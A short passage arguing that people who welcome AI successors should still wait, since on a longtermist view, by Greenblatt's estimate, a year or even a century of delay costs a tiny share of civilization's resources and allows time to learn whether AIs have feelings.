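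Anyone who likes the idea of AI successors has a good reason to wait. On the view that counts trillions of future lives equally, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the resources civilization could ever use, by Greenblatt's estimate. A century's delay would lose perhaps a ten-millionth, and people could use that time to find out whether the AIs feel anything before leaving them the universe.
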